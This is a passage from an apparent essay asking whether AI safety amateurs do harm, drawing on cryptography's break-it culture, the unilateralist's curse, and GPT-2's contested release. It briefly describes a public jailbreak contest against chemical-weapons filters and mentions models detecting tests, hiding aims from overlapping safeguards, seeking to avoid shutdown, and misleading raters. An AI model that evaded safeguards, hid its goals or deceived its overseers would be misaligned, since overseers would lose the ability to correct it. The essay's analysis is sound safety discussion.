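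All of this depends on where alignment research falls on the curve, and Yudkowsky assumed the odds for his fictional company. Readers objected that someone who gives odds of a million to one should be able to make a million such predictions and be wrong about once. Nobody has a record like that in predicting new technology.

### Ciphers that their designers can't break

Cryptographers have much better evidence about amateurs than a dialogue provides. Schneier (1998) addressed a memo in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, to amateur cipher designers, who were sending him about two new ciphers a week. He told them that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create a cipher they can't break themselves, but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying.

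Schneier passed on a story about an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer the same cipher. Each time the cryptographer broke it, the amateur fixed it and brought it back. After a few rounds, the cryptographer put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack, and told the amateur to take one and not come back until he had discovered the other two. The amateur never came back. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client of Schneier's with no cryptographic training, whose cipher Schneier's firm broke in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the new version in two days. The client was only removing flaws that other people had found for him, but he could have taken the extra day as a sign of progress.

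Some amateur cryptographic designs go into use. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) describes an analysis of a home-made scheme in a protocol for electricity grids. The analysts could recover the secret key with 13 queries, or with 4 queries and a modest amount of computing.

*Schneier's Law* quotes Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, who complained in 1864 that everybody slightly acquainted with deciphering believed he could construct a cipher nobody else could read. It connects this with a study by Dunning and Kruger, in which people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Some of that gap would appear even if everyone guessed at random, because people near the bottom of a scale have more room to guess too high than too low. The study also found that people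 who got better at the task got better at seeing their limits. If that holds for safety work, training beginners will do more to reduce their overconfidence than keeping them out.

Schneier, too, admitted that amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers. But he objected that nobody has time to find out which ones, and that a designer's failure to break their own cipher is no evidence that it is strong.

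### Experts fail the same test

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite everyone to attack them, rather than relying on the designers, however distinguished, to know when they have succeeded. In 1998, an open competition to choose a new American encryption standard gave them 15 candidates to attack. Schneier's team had spent more than a thousand hours attacking its own entry and had also published attacks on two rivals.

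A later competition shows how much experts need this. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to SIKE, a design submitted by a team of 17. It survived three rounds of public scrutiny, and NIST advanced it to a fourth in July 2022. Later that month, two researchers in Belgium posted an attack that recovered its secret keys.

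SIKE let two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Each computer took a long chain of secret steps from one elliptic curve (a kind of equation much used in cryptography) to another, and published the final curve. The method also required each computer to publish where its chain sent two known points. The designers assumed that nobody could reconstruct the chain from this information. Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used a theorem from 1997 to turn the extra points into a test for guesses. An attacker can guess the first few steps, check them, and then move on to the next few. Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, but if it clicked at every correct digit, a thief could open it in at most a hundred tries.

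*Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022) relayed the news to the competition's mailing list. At that point, the attack took about 62 minutes on one processor core to break SIKE at its lowest security level. A later version of the attack took about ten minutes for that level and just over three hours for the highest. SIKE's designers accepted the result and advised people to stop using SIKE, and NIST dropped it. The theorem had been in print for 14 years when cryptographers proposed the underlying method in 2011, and another 11 years passed before anyone saw what the theorem implied.

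SIKE was one of many designs in the competition that researchers broke. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) examined all 69 designs in the first round. It counted a design as broken if attacking its smallest proposed version was known to be easier than searching for the key of a standard cipher. Researchers broke 20 designs during that round. According to Bernstein, by November 2023 they had broken 48% of the 69, including 25% of those still unbroken at the end of the first round and 36% of those NIST had picked to continue. NIST's experts would therefore have had a lower failure rate if they had kept every unbroken design. Bernstein is an interested party, since he had a design in the competition and has long criticised NIST, but his definition is public and anyone can check his count.

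Experts' designs also tend to lose their safety margins gradually. In *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), Bernstein recalls a 2010 cryptographic design based on lattices, a kind of mathematical grid. Its designers thought that breaking it would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many later papers each took a few bits off that figure, until the design's successors had to use much larger lattices. Bernstein lists further attack speedups from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026.

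This record supports Yudkowsky's premise but weakens it as an argument against dabblers. If hardly anyone can see the flaws in their own designs, failing to see them doesn't distinguish dabblers from experts. Experts' designs do have far fewer flaws, and experts know to ask other people to check their work, but beginners can quickly learn to ask too.

AI safety researchers can use only part of this method, though. Strangers can break a cipher before anyone depends on it, so the break does no real harm. Researchers can attack a filter, a proof or a current model in the same way, but they can't safely hold a public contest to see whether an AI able to escape human control would do so.

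### Building and breaking

Schneier advised newcomers to start by breaking ciphers, because a breaker has to find only one flaw while a builder has to stop every attack. He told them to begin with ciphers that other people had already broken, without looking up the answer, and then try new ones. Conferences would usually accept attacks from unknown people, even when they rejected ciphers from unknown designers.

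Large numbers of mediocre outsiders are more useful for finding flaws than for designing safe systems. Suppose that each of 300 outsiders has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%. If each instead has a 1% chance of designing a safe system, they will produce about three safe systems and 297 unsafe ones, and somebody will still have to work out which ones are safe.

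A successful attack is also easy to verify. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a small version of SIKE. Two days after the news reached the mailing list, Sutherland (2022) promised in the slides *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* to solve it in front of the audience in under five minutes with the attackers' code. The audience could check the result without knowing who Castryck and Decru were. This is also the best answer to Coral's worry about hiring, because an employer with no security mindset can ask what a candidate has broken and check the answer. Schneier says that is the first question to ask anyone who vouches for a security system.

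AI developers have begun to pay outsiders for this kind of work. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past new filters on one of its Claude models and extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. More than 300 people took part over about a week. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Nearly everyone failed, so breaking the filters took skill too, but the failed attempts did no damage and the few successful ones revealed weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had missed.

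Contests like this mostly test whether a model will give a forbidden answer, which anyone can recognise on sight. Showing that a model is hiding a bad goal is much harder. An outsider who claims to have found such a goal may have found only an odd reply, and experienced people will have to spend time working out which it is.

### Doubts about the mindset itself

Some readers of the dialogues denied that security mindset is a separate talent. One of their examples was PayPal. Its founders hadn't foreseen that fraud would be a problem, which by Coral's standards should have made them hopeless, but the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. Readers also disputed Coral's claim that every part of an operating system an attacker can reach has to be robust. The operating system Qubes runs programs in separate compartments, so mainly the thin layer between the compartments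 has to be robust. Defenders of the dialogues replied that Yudkowsky meant to present the idea rather than prove it.

Yudkowsky himself is the best counterexample to the idea that security mindset is inborn. He took five years to see the danger in his 1997 plans, so if people either have the mindset from birth or never get it, he doesn't have it. More plausibly, he acquired it. But he was clever and still missed the flaw for those five years, which supports the premise that people can lack the skill without knowing it.

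Other critics distrust the judgement of security professionals. Experts look foolish if they dismiss an attack that then happens, but if they warn of one that never comes, people forget the warning. Experts therefore have a reason to list everything that might go wrong, however unlikely, and they may mistake a beginner's accurate sense of proportion for naivety.

False alarms matter little when the remedy is easy. Coral cites companies that sent email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, assuming nobody would receive the replies. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving their bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could easily have prevented this by using an address they controlled. In AI safety, the remedy may be to delay a useful system by years, in which case it matters a great deal whether the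 alarm is false.

### Experts in AI who are new to AI safety

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that credentials in AI don't show who has the skill, because most AI researchers have never worked on safety. He compares them to an expert on cement, who knows a lot about buildings but not necessarily where to put the emergency exits. Yampolskiy wants to reduce scepticism about AI risk, so he has a motive to discount the sceptics' expertise.

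For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

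Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard of it. This is the field's name for the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Among academics the figure was 70%. A third of all respondents were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, but none were with machine-learning algorithms. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

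People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, so variation in one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it.

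The sample is too small and too self-selected to give reliable percentages for AI experts in general. Only about one in ten people replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study. Respondents could also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Many of the 51% who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control didn't know the name for this idea.

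The survey shows that many accomplished AI researchers are beginners in safety, but not that they are unaware of it. They ticked a box to say they hadn't heard of a concept, so they could see that gap as soon as somebody pointed to it, and they could fill it with a day's reading. A lack of security mindset is harder to detect, and Field didn't test for it.

### Is alignment a security problem?

Every argument from cryptography assumes that aligning an AI is like defending a system against an intelligent attacker. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks nobody knows whether this is true. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026), Irving describes two possible worlds.

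In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what their designers specified and what the designers meant. A single weakness can be fatal, and a partial solution is dangerous because people trust it. In "Basinland", alignment is hard, but nothing is working against the designers. A system in training is like a ball rolling over a landscape with many hollows, some good and some bad. If designers can get it close to a good hollow, further training and help from other AIs will pull it the rest of the way. Small errors don't matter much, and several partial solutions can combine into a complete one.

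Yudkowsky's premise is strong in Adversaria. A designer there needs an argument with no false steps, can't find the false steps by looking at his own work, and may get no second chance after a capable system has found them. Someone with no security mindset shouldn't design anything there that others will rely on. The premise is much weaker in Basinland, where a beginner's mistake will usually show up as a worse result in training, so she can see it and try again. She can contribute one useful piece without understanding everything, and the project is probably in the steep part of the logistic curve, where small improvements count. She could still wrongly think that a system is near a good hollow.

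Current AI gives some support to both pictures. Assistants behave well on most requests even though their training is full of approximations, which would be surprising if every small error were fatal. But some models can detect when they are being tested, which is the sort of problem a security engineer expects. Irving adds that which picture proves right may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems.

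He himself concluded that the field should recruit more outsiders. He estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of them on a handful of approaches, and he hoped that complexity theorists, economists or cognitive scientists might see something everyone else had missed. They could help to build in Basinland, but in Adversaria most of them would be more useful attacking other people's designs, at least until they had broken a few.

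## Whether well-meant safety work can be worse than none

A beginner who can't see the flaws in her own safety work will probably fail. That is a reason to discourage her only if a failed attempt leaves the world worse off than no attempt. Switching on a powerful and badly designed AI obviously could do that, but failed research usually changes nothing, so anyone who thinks it does harm has to explain how.

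People have proposed three ways that well-meant safety work could be worse than none. In a *near miss*, a safety effort succeeds in most respects but fails in a decisive one, and the outcome might be worse than if nobody had tried. In *false reassurance*, safety work persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have held back. In *capability spillover*, safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds up their development.

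### Almost friendly

*The AI design space near the FAI* ("FAI" stands for Friendly AI), a LessWrong draft from 2012 or earlier, gives a lurid version of the near-miss argument. The writer, a game developer, imagines an AI that loves people but concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, that humanity should be put down like a sick old dog. It releases a virus that keeps everyone blissfully happy until they die. Another imagined AI cuts people's brains in two to satisfy the slightly different wishes of each half. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to do either.

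The writer compares designs close to Friendly AI to a minefield, and says that testing them by running them is like looking for mines by hitting the ground. If an AI's goals can be off in ten ways, a design can also be within tolerance on each one and still be too far off overall. The geometric analogy is a ball that just fits inside a cube, which fills about 52% of the cube in three dimensions but only about 0.25% in ten.

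The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that nearly friendly AIs would do things worse than killing everyone, the second is that attempts at friendliness would produce such AIs fairly often, and the third is that AIs with no special concern for people would leave them alone fairly often. The draft gives several reasons to expect the third. An AI of that kind might wreck its own goals before it became dangerous, as a chess program would if it could change how it scores positions. It might prefer to keep complicated things that it couldn't rebuild. Or it might not want the Earth's resources badly enough to refuse people a small share. The writer also points out that evolution had no concern for other species, yet it produced humans, who keep a list of endangered species.

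Readers disputed all of this. One replied that nearly any AI with large ambitions would kill people for a very slight convenience, since human bodies are made of useful material and are nearby. Another thought the draft's horrible examples sounded better than dying. A third said people are nowhere near reliable enough to get that close to Friendly AI and are far more likely to build an AI that kills everyone.

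If the third reader is right, the danger of near misses comes mainly from good teams, because an amateur would have to get almost everything right to produce one.

The comparison with an indifferent AI is also less relevant now, because developers train all the leading models to be useful to people, which is what customers pay for. If the dangerous AIs are those with goals about people, then commercial AI already carries that risk, and safety researchers don't remove it by staying out of the field.

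### A higher climb and a longer fall

A rock climber four feet off the ground asks you for chalk. You are certain that she will fall sooner or later. The chalk will improve her grip, so she will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones. You shouldn't give it to her. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), argue that safety measures for AI are like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

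1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. You should expect a first failure to do more harm if it comes when AI is more powerful.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this argument partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but hardly anyone believes the conclusion, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't let scalpels grow more dangerous, and an antiviral drug is worth having if an AI is about to infect someone. They would also consider bolting handles to the cliff, because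 handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that failure is certain unless safety improves faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Fallible people have to design and install every safeguard. Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, safety will sometimes fall behind, and a short lapse is enough for a disaster.

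Safety work can be worse than none even if it has a good chance of preventing the first failure, because it may instead postpone that failure and make it worse. If postponement would make the failure ten times worse, for example, the work is worthwhile only if it has a better than 90% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

But that calculation, like the argument itself, counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be 15 times deadlier, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should save it. They agree, but argue that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. A small disaster might lead people to prevent larger ones, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings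 the largest one sooner.

So the argument works only if an early accident would stop or slow AI development. But an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested might apologise, fix the fault and carry on, and then the larger failure would come anyway.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade the public to ban dangerous research. In *Automation and Its Discontents* (2025), Sterri and Skjelbred reply that they doubt it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that this would lead to a ban, because companies would describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were too powerful to stop, giving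 no warning at all.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they want people to make use of accidents that happen, and don't propose to cause or allow any. That is sensible, but it is no reason to stop preventing accidents. In the same reply they treat the failure of alignment as likely rather than certain. This is consistent with the first premise of the climbing argument, since an accident could kill 10,000 people without alignment failing for good. But it leaves much more room for safety work to matter.

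One reader of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract objected that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause in AI development, which, unlike chalk, keeps the climber where she is. Another reader said that companies are rushing ahead even without any promising way to align their systems. If so, withholding safety work won't stop them from advancing.

The argument is most convincing when a developer thinks a safeguard is much better than it is. Developers usually rely on several safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different techniques may share the same weaknesses and so fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, because the model has learned to hide its aims,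 one in ten gets through. A developer who wrongly assumes the failures are independent will think the system is a hundred times safer than it is, and may put it in charge of something important.

### Visible problems and hidden ones

Successful safety work could also cause false reassurance. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if they can't. Leaders probably won't release an AI until its legible problems are solved, but they may well release it with illegible ones unsolved. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

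Suppose the visible problems will take six years to solve and the hidden ones eight, and a company will release its AI as soon as it has solved the visible ones. The hidden problems will then still be two years from a solution. If new recruits help solve the visible problems in four years, the hidden ones will be four years from a solution when the AI is released.

Dai thought of this while wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had been asking for more philosophers in the field for years. He decided that he really wanted people to work on the hidden problems, and above all to make them visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, adds that many hidden problems are philosophical. He suggests it may be more effective to convince decision-makers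 that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see.

A commenter on the first post doubted that leaders wait even for the visible problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. Competition probably affects how long they wait. In a formal model of rival states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind waits until it catches up to use a risky technology if it isn't very capable or its rivals are only moderately hostile. So Dai's argument applies best to cautious developers with weak competition, and there may not be many of them.

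Solving visible problems may also be how researchers get to the hidden ones. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks aligning today's models builds knowledge needed to align much more capable ones.

An amateur who solved a visible problem well enough to change a company's release date would be more than a dabbler. Amateurs may have an advantage with hidden problems, which funders neglect, because someone without a funder can work on anything. But the commenter who doubted that leaders wait also suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and a person working alone would have trouble telling which ones those are.

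### Safety research that helped to build AI

The best-known dispute about capability spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Christiano helped develop. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers wanted a way to teach an AI goals that nobody could write down, but RLHF also turned out to be a good way to make a chatbot that people would pay for. Sterri and Skjelbred say that RLHF and other alignment techniques were arguably crucial to the commercial success of AI.

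Christiano's general defence is that he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full time, whereas he is a much larger part of the effort to align it. If 100,000 people were advancing AI and 100 were aligning it, one more person would add 0.001% to the first group and 1% to the second. One objection is that a person who is right about where AI is going, when most of the field is wrong, can speed it up far more than a head count suggests. RLHF supports this objection, since a small group developed it and the whole industry adopted it. But companies had plenty of reasons to make their models follow instructions, and would probably have found another method before long. The harm is therefore limited to the effects of having such a method sooner, and nobody knows how much sooner RLHF made it available.

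One critic in the discussion of Dai's post complained instead that work on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. The critic's main example was RLHF, presumably because it can teach a model to please its raters with false answers.

An earlier dispute concerned research that never led to a product. A commenter on the near-miss draft suspected that an AI might need new theory about how an agent reasons about itself before it could be truly dangerous. The Singularity Institute was supporting such theory, so the commenter feared the institute might be "one of the most dangerous institutions around". Another commenter replied that a chess computer wins without reasoning about itself, and that an AI could probably take over the world without doing so either. The institute's theory seems to have had little to do with later advances in AI.

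All of these people were professionals, or at least worked for an organisation with a research budget. Safety research can speed up AI only if it works and other people use it, and amateurs' research rarely meets both conditions.

Another commenter on Dai's post complained that fear of spillover discourages people from trying concrete ideas, and thought it had almost certainly slowed safety research more than AI development. Someone else believed the opposite, but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

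### Harm or no effect?

Someone once asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years from now, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to say what had happened. He could think of many ways it might have done harm, such as crowding out better researchers, talking people into a mistake, giving cover to irresponsible projects, making people worry less or bringing dangerous AI sooner. But he thought the possibility that his work wouldn't matter was typically far more important, at least for someone making a serious effort to do good. Changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of work, so he doubted that people often do it by accident. He made an exception for people who seek power or try to undermine others' plans, and he had some sympathy for extreme caution in fields like biosecurity, where doing damage is easier than doing good.

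Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good, often say that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the same reasoning should lead effective altruists to expect a few projects to do orders of magnitude more harm. A class of projects could therefore be harmful overall even if almost every project in it did some good.

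Kokotajlo and Oprea argue partly from crowding out. If you take on an important job and fail, somebody more competent may have left it to you, and the loss is then as large as your success would have been. This could apply to a dabbler, but only if the more competent person noticed him and stepped aside. A weekend project is unlikely to put anyone off, though a famous researcher or a well-funded institute is more likely to. Christiano worried that people felt they had to engage with his ideas to be taken seriously. Kokotajlo and Oprea also note that a project's effect is often the product of many separate factors, which gives a few projects enormous effects. That is a reason to expect extreme results, but it doesn't show how many of them will be bad.

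A reader of a summary of the article suggested that AI safety itself might be an example of the harmful extreme, because the top two or three AI companies all grew out of concern about safety. Another replied that the same people might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose amateurs start 1,000 safety projects, of which 960 have no effect, 39 each do one unit of good, and one does harm.

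| Harm from the one bad project (units) | Total effect of all 1,000 | Average per project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +29 | +0.029 |
| 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −61 | −0.061 |

In every row, 96% of the projects have no effect, so Christiano is right about the typical project. The whole effort is harmful on average if the chance of harm times its size exceeds the chance of benefit times its size. A disaster of 100 units would make the effort harmful if it happened once in 1,000 projects. If it happened once in 10,000, it would do an average of 10 units of harm per 1,000 projects, and the effort would be well worth making.

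Observers can't easily tell from experience which case is the real one. Someone who watched 200 of these projects would have an 82% chance of never seeing the bad kind, in which case they would naturally conclude that amateurs are harmless.

The size of the harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment probably does more harm than good, because criminals can make more use of an AI that follows instructions. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replied that surveillance, for example, will improve with or without alignment research, so we shouldn't blame the research for all of it. Yum had also left out the main benefit, a lower chance that people lose control of AI altogether. In the table, a harm that someone else would have caused a month later should count only for that month.

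### Who can do that much harm?

The 1,000 amateur projects would be harmful overall only if one of them did more than 39 times as much harm as a useful one does good. Amateurs seldom have enough influence to do that much harm. If an amateur posted a bad test for dishonest models online, it would lead to disaster only if a company adopted the test, failed to check it and released a dangerous model because of the result. A large company's own safety team can cause the same disaster much more easily, because managers already trust the team and it has direct access to the model. This is a reason to have outsiders check the team's work, but not to close the team, since it also does far more good than an amateur when it succeeds.

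Amateurs who build things can do more damage. A hobbyist might add a safety filter to an open-weight model and then give the model access to his email, his bank account and the internet. He wouldn't have done so without the filter, so the filter has made him less safe, along with anyone the model cheats or attacks.

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* recommends matching your expertise to the difficulty of the project, which dabblers are by definition bad at. It also recommends avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. This matters most for publication, because nobody can take back a method for making AI more powerful once other people have copied it, and an amateur can publish one without anybody's permission.

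## Why many people acting alone raise the chance of harm

If a hundred people know a method that is dangerous to publish, ninety-nine may keep quiet and the last one can still post it online. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A harmful act is more likely to happen when any one of many well-meaning people can do it alone.

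One example is the spread of rabbits in Australia. Many Australians in the 1850s could have introduced wild rabbits but didn't. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's good judgement didn't prevent this, because Austin could release the rabbits without anyone's help.

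### The formula

Suppose an act is in fact harmful, *n* people could each do it, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If they make their mistakes independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If twenty people each have a 5% chance of misjudging, independently of one another, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one errs is therefore about 64%.

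| People who could act | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A hundred people who err 1% of the time are about as dangerous as twenty who err 5% of the time. So when a field grows fivefold, its members have to become roughly five times as careful to keep the risk from rising. AI safety has grown much more than that since 2017.

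Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. People underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it, but the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and the highest estimate gets worse as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with a theorem of the mathematician Condorcet, which implies that the average judgement of a reasonably competent group improves as the group grows.

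The chance *p* that a person mistakes a harmful act for a good one depends on how bad the act is. If its harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16%, and with four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, that chance is only about 3% even with twenty people. The curse is worst when people are very uncertain, and people who work on AI safety are very uncertain about the effects of nearly everything they do.

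An amateur presumably errs more often than a trained person. If one of the twenty has a 30% chance of misjudging the act, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it rises from 64% to 74%. That person adds about as much risk as seven careful people would.

But the 64% depends on the twenty people making their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same persuasive essay and were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 5%, the same as for one person. Real groups fall in between. Many people in AI safety read the same websites and go through the same few training programmes, which makes their errors similar. Outsiders make different errors. That helps when people are looking for flaws in a design, because only one of them has to find a flaw, but it is dangerous here because one person's mistake is enough to cause harm.

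### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. The paper discusses several ways to do this.

People could share their evidence until they agree before anyone acts. This takes time, and someone who has found a dangerous method may not know who else has found it. If the question is whether to publish the method, explaining it to everyone concerned may cause the harm that the cautious ones wanted to avoid. People also go on disagreeing after they have heard the same facts.

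Someone who can't consult the others could still correct for the curse by considering what it would mean if he were the only person in favour. It would probably mean that he had made the biggest mistake. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for a similar reason, since the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize most. In one worked example, people's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, he should go ahead when he estimates the act's value at above 0. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. In practice, hardly anyone knows how many others could act or can put a number on the value of publishing a paper.

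The remaining approach is to leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A dissenter can go on believing that everybody else is wrong, but doesn't act on it. In the twenty-person example, letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would cut the risk from 64% to 5%. Under majority vote, a wrong decision would take eleven or more mistaken people, which would happen about once in two billion votes if their errors were independent. That figure is unrealistic as a forecast, because a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Assuming independence overstates the danger of acting alone, but it overstates the benefit of voting even more.

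A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to do the act, but point out that this group may be skewed, since people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. A vote on building powerful AI among those who can build it would have this fault. When no vote is possible, a person can imagine one and act only if he thinks most of his peers would approve. This is easy to do, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

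Groups do sometimes coordinate to limit risk. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

### A student's copy of GPT-2

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and released one with 124 million. It feared that people would use the larger model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and fill social media with abuse. Informed people immediately disagreed about this decision. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI,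 and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) presented a case for releasing the full model, without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have done so. Others called withholding the model a publicity stunt.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided to build the withheld model himself. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google gave him free computing through a programme for researchers that didn't ask for formal qualifications. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he would release his copy on 1 July. He argued at length that making this particular technology public might help people learn to cope with misinformation. He also asked anyone who thought he was wrong to convince him.

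The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* collects what Leahy wrote about the replies. Many of the people who contacted him, perhaps most, supported the release. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the decision much more than its announcement suggested. Clark also told him about possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold back.

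Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, changed Leahy's mind. Leahy concluded that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones, before someone created something truly dangerous, and that this mattered more to his decision than GPT-2 itself. If people who delayed a release were ridiculed or lost out to rivals, he reasoned, everyone would rush. On 13 June he announced that he wouldn't release the model, though he stood by most of his original arguments.

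By then it had emerged that the copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so publishing it would have made no practical difference. A LessWrong commenter suspected that Leahy had found a dignified way out of an embarrassing failure, and Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. The post's author thought the arguments had influenced Leahy more than pride had, since an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI hadn't changed his mind. Another commenter thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before announcing a deadline. That would have been more polite, but Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if the plan hadn't been public.

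If Leahy had followed the majority of the replies, he would probably have released the model. He decided not to because someone took the time to give one good argument to a student he didn't know.

Other people could build the model too. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Later that summer Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a similar model. They were master's students at Brown University, and they also released their training data (Brown University, *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, 2023). They published the model partly to show that it was feasible, according to OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and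 colleagues, 2019).

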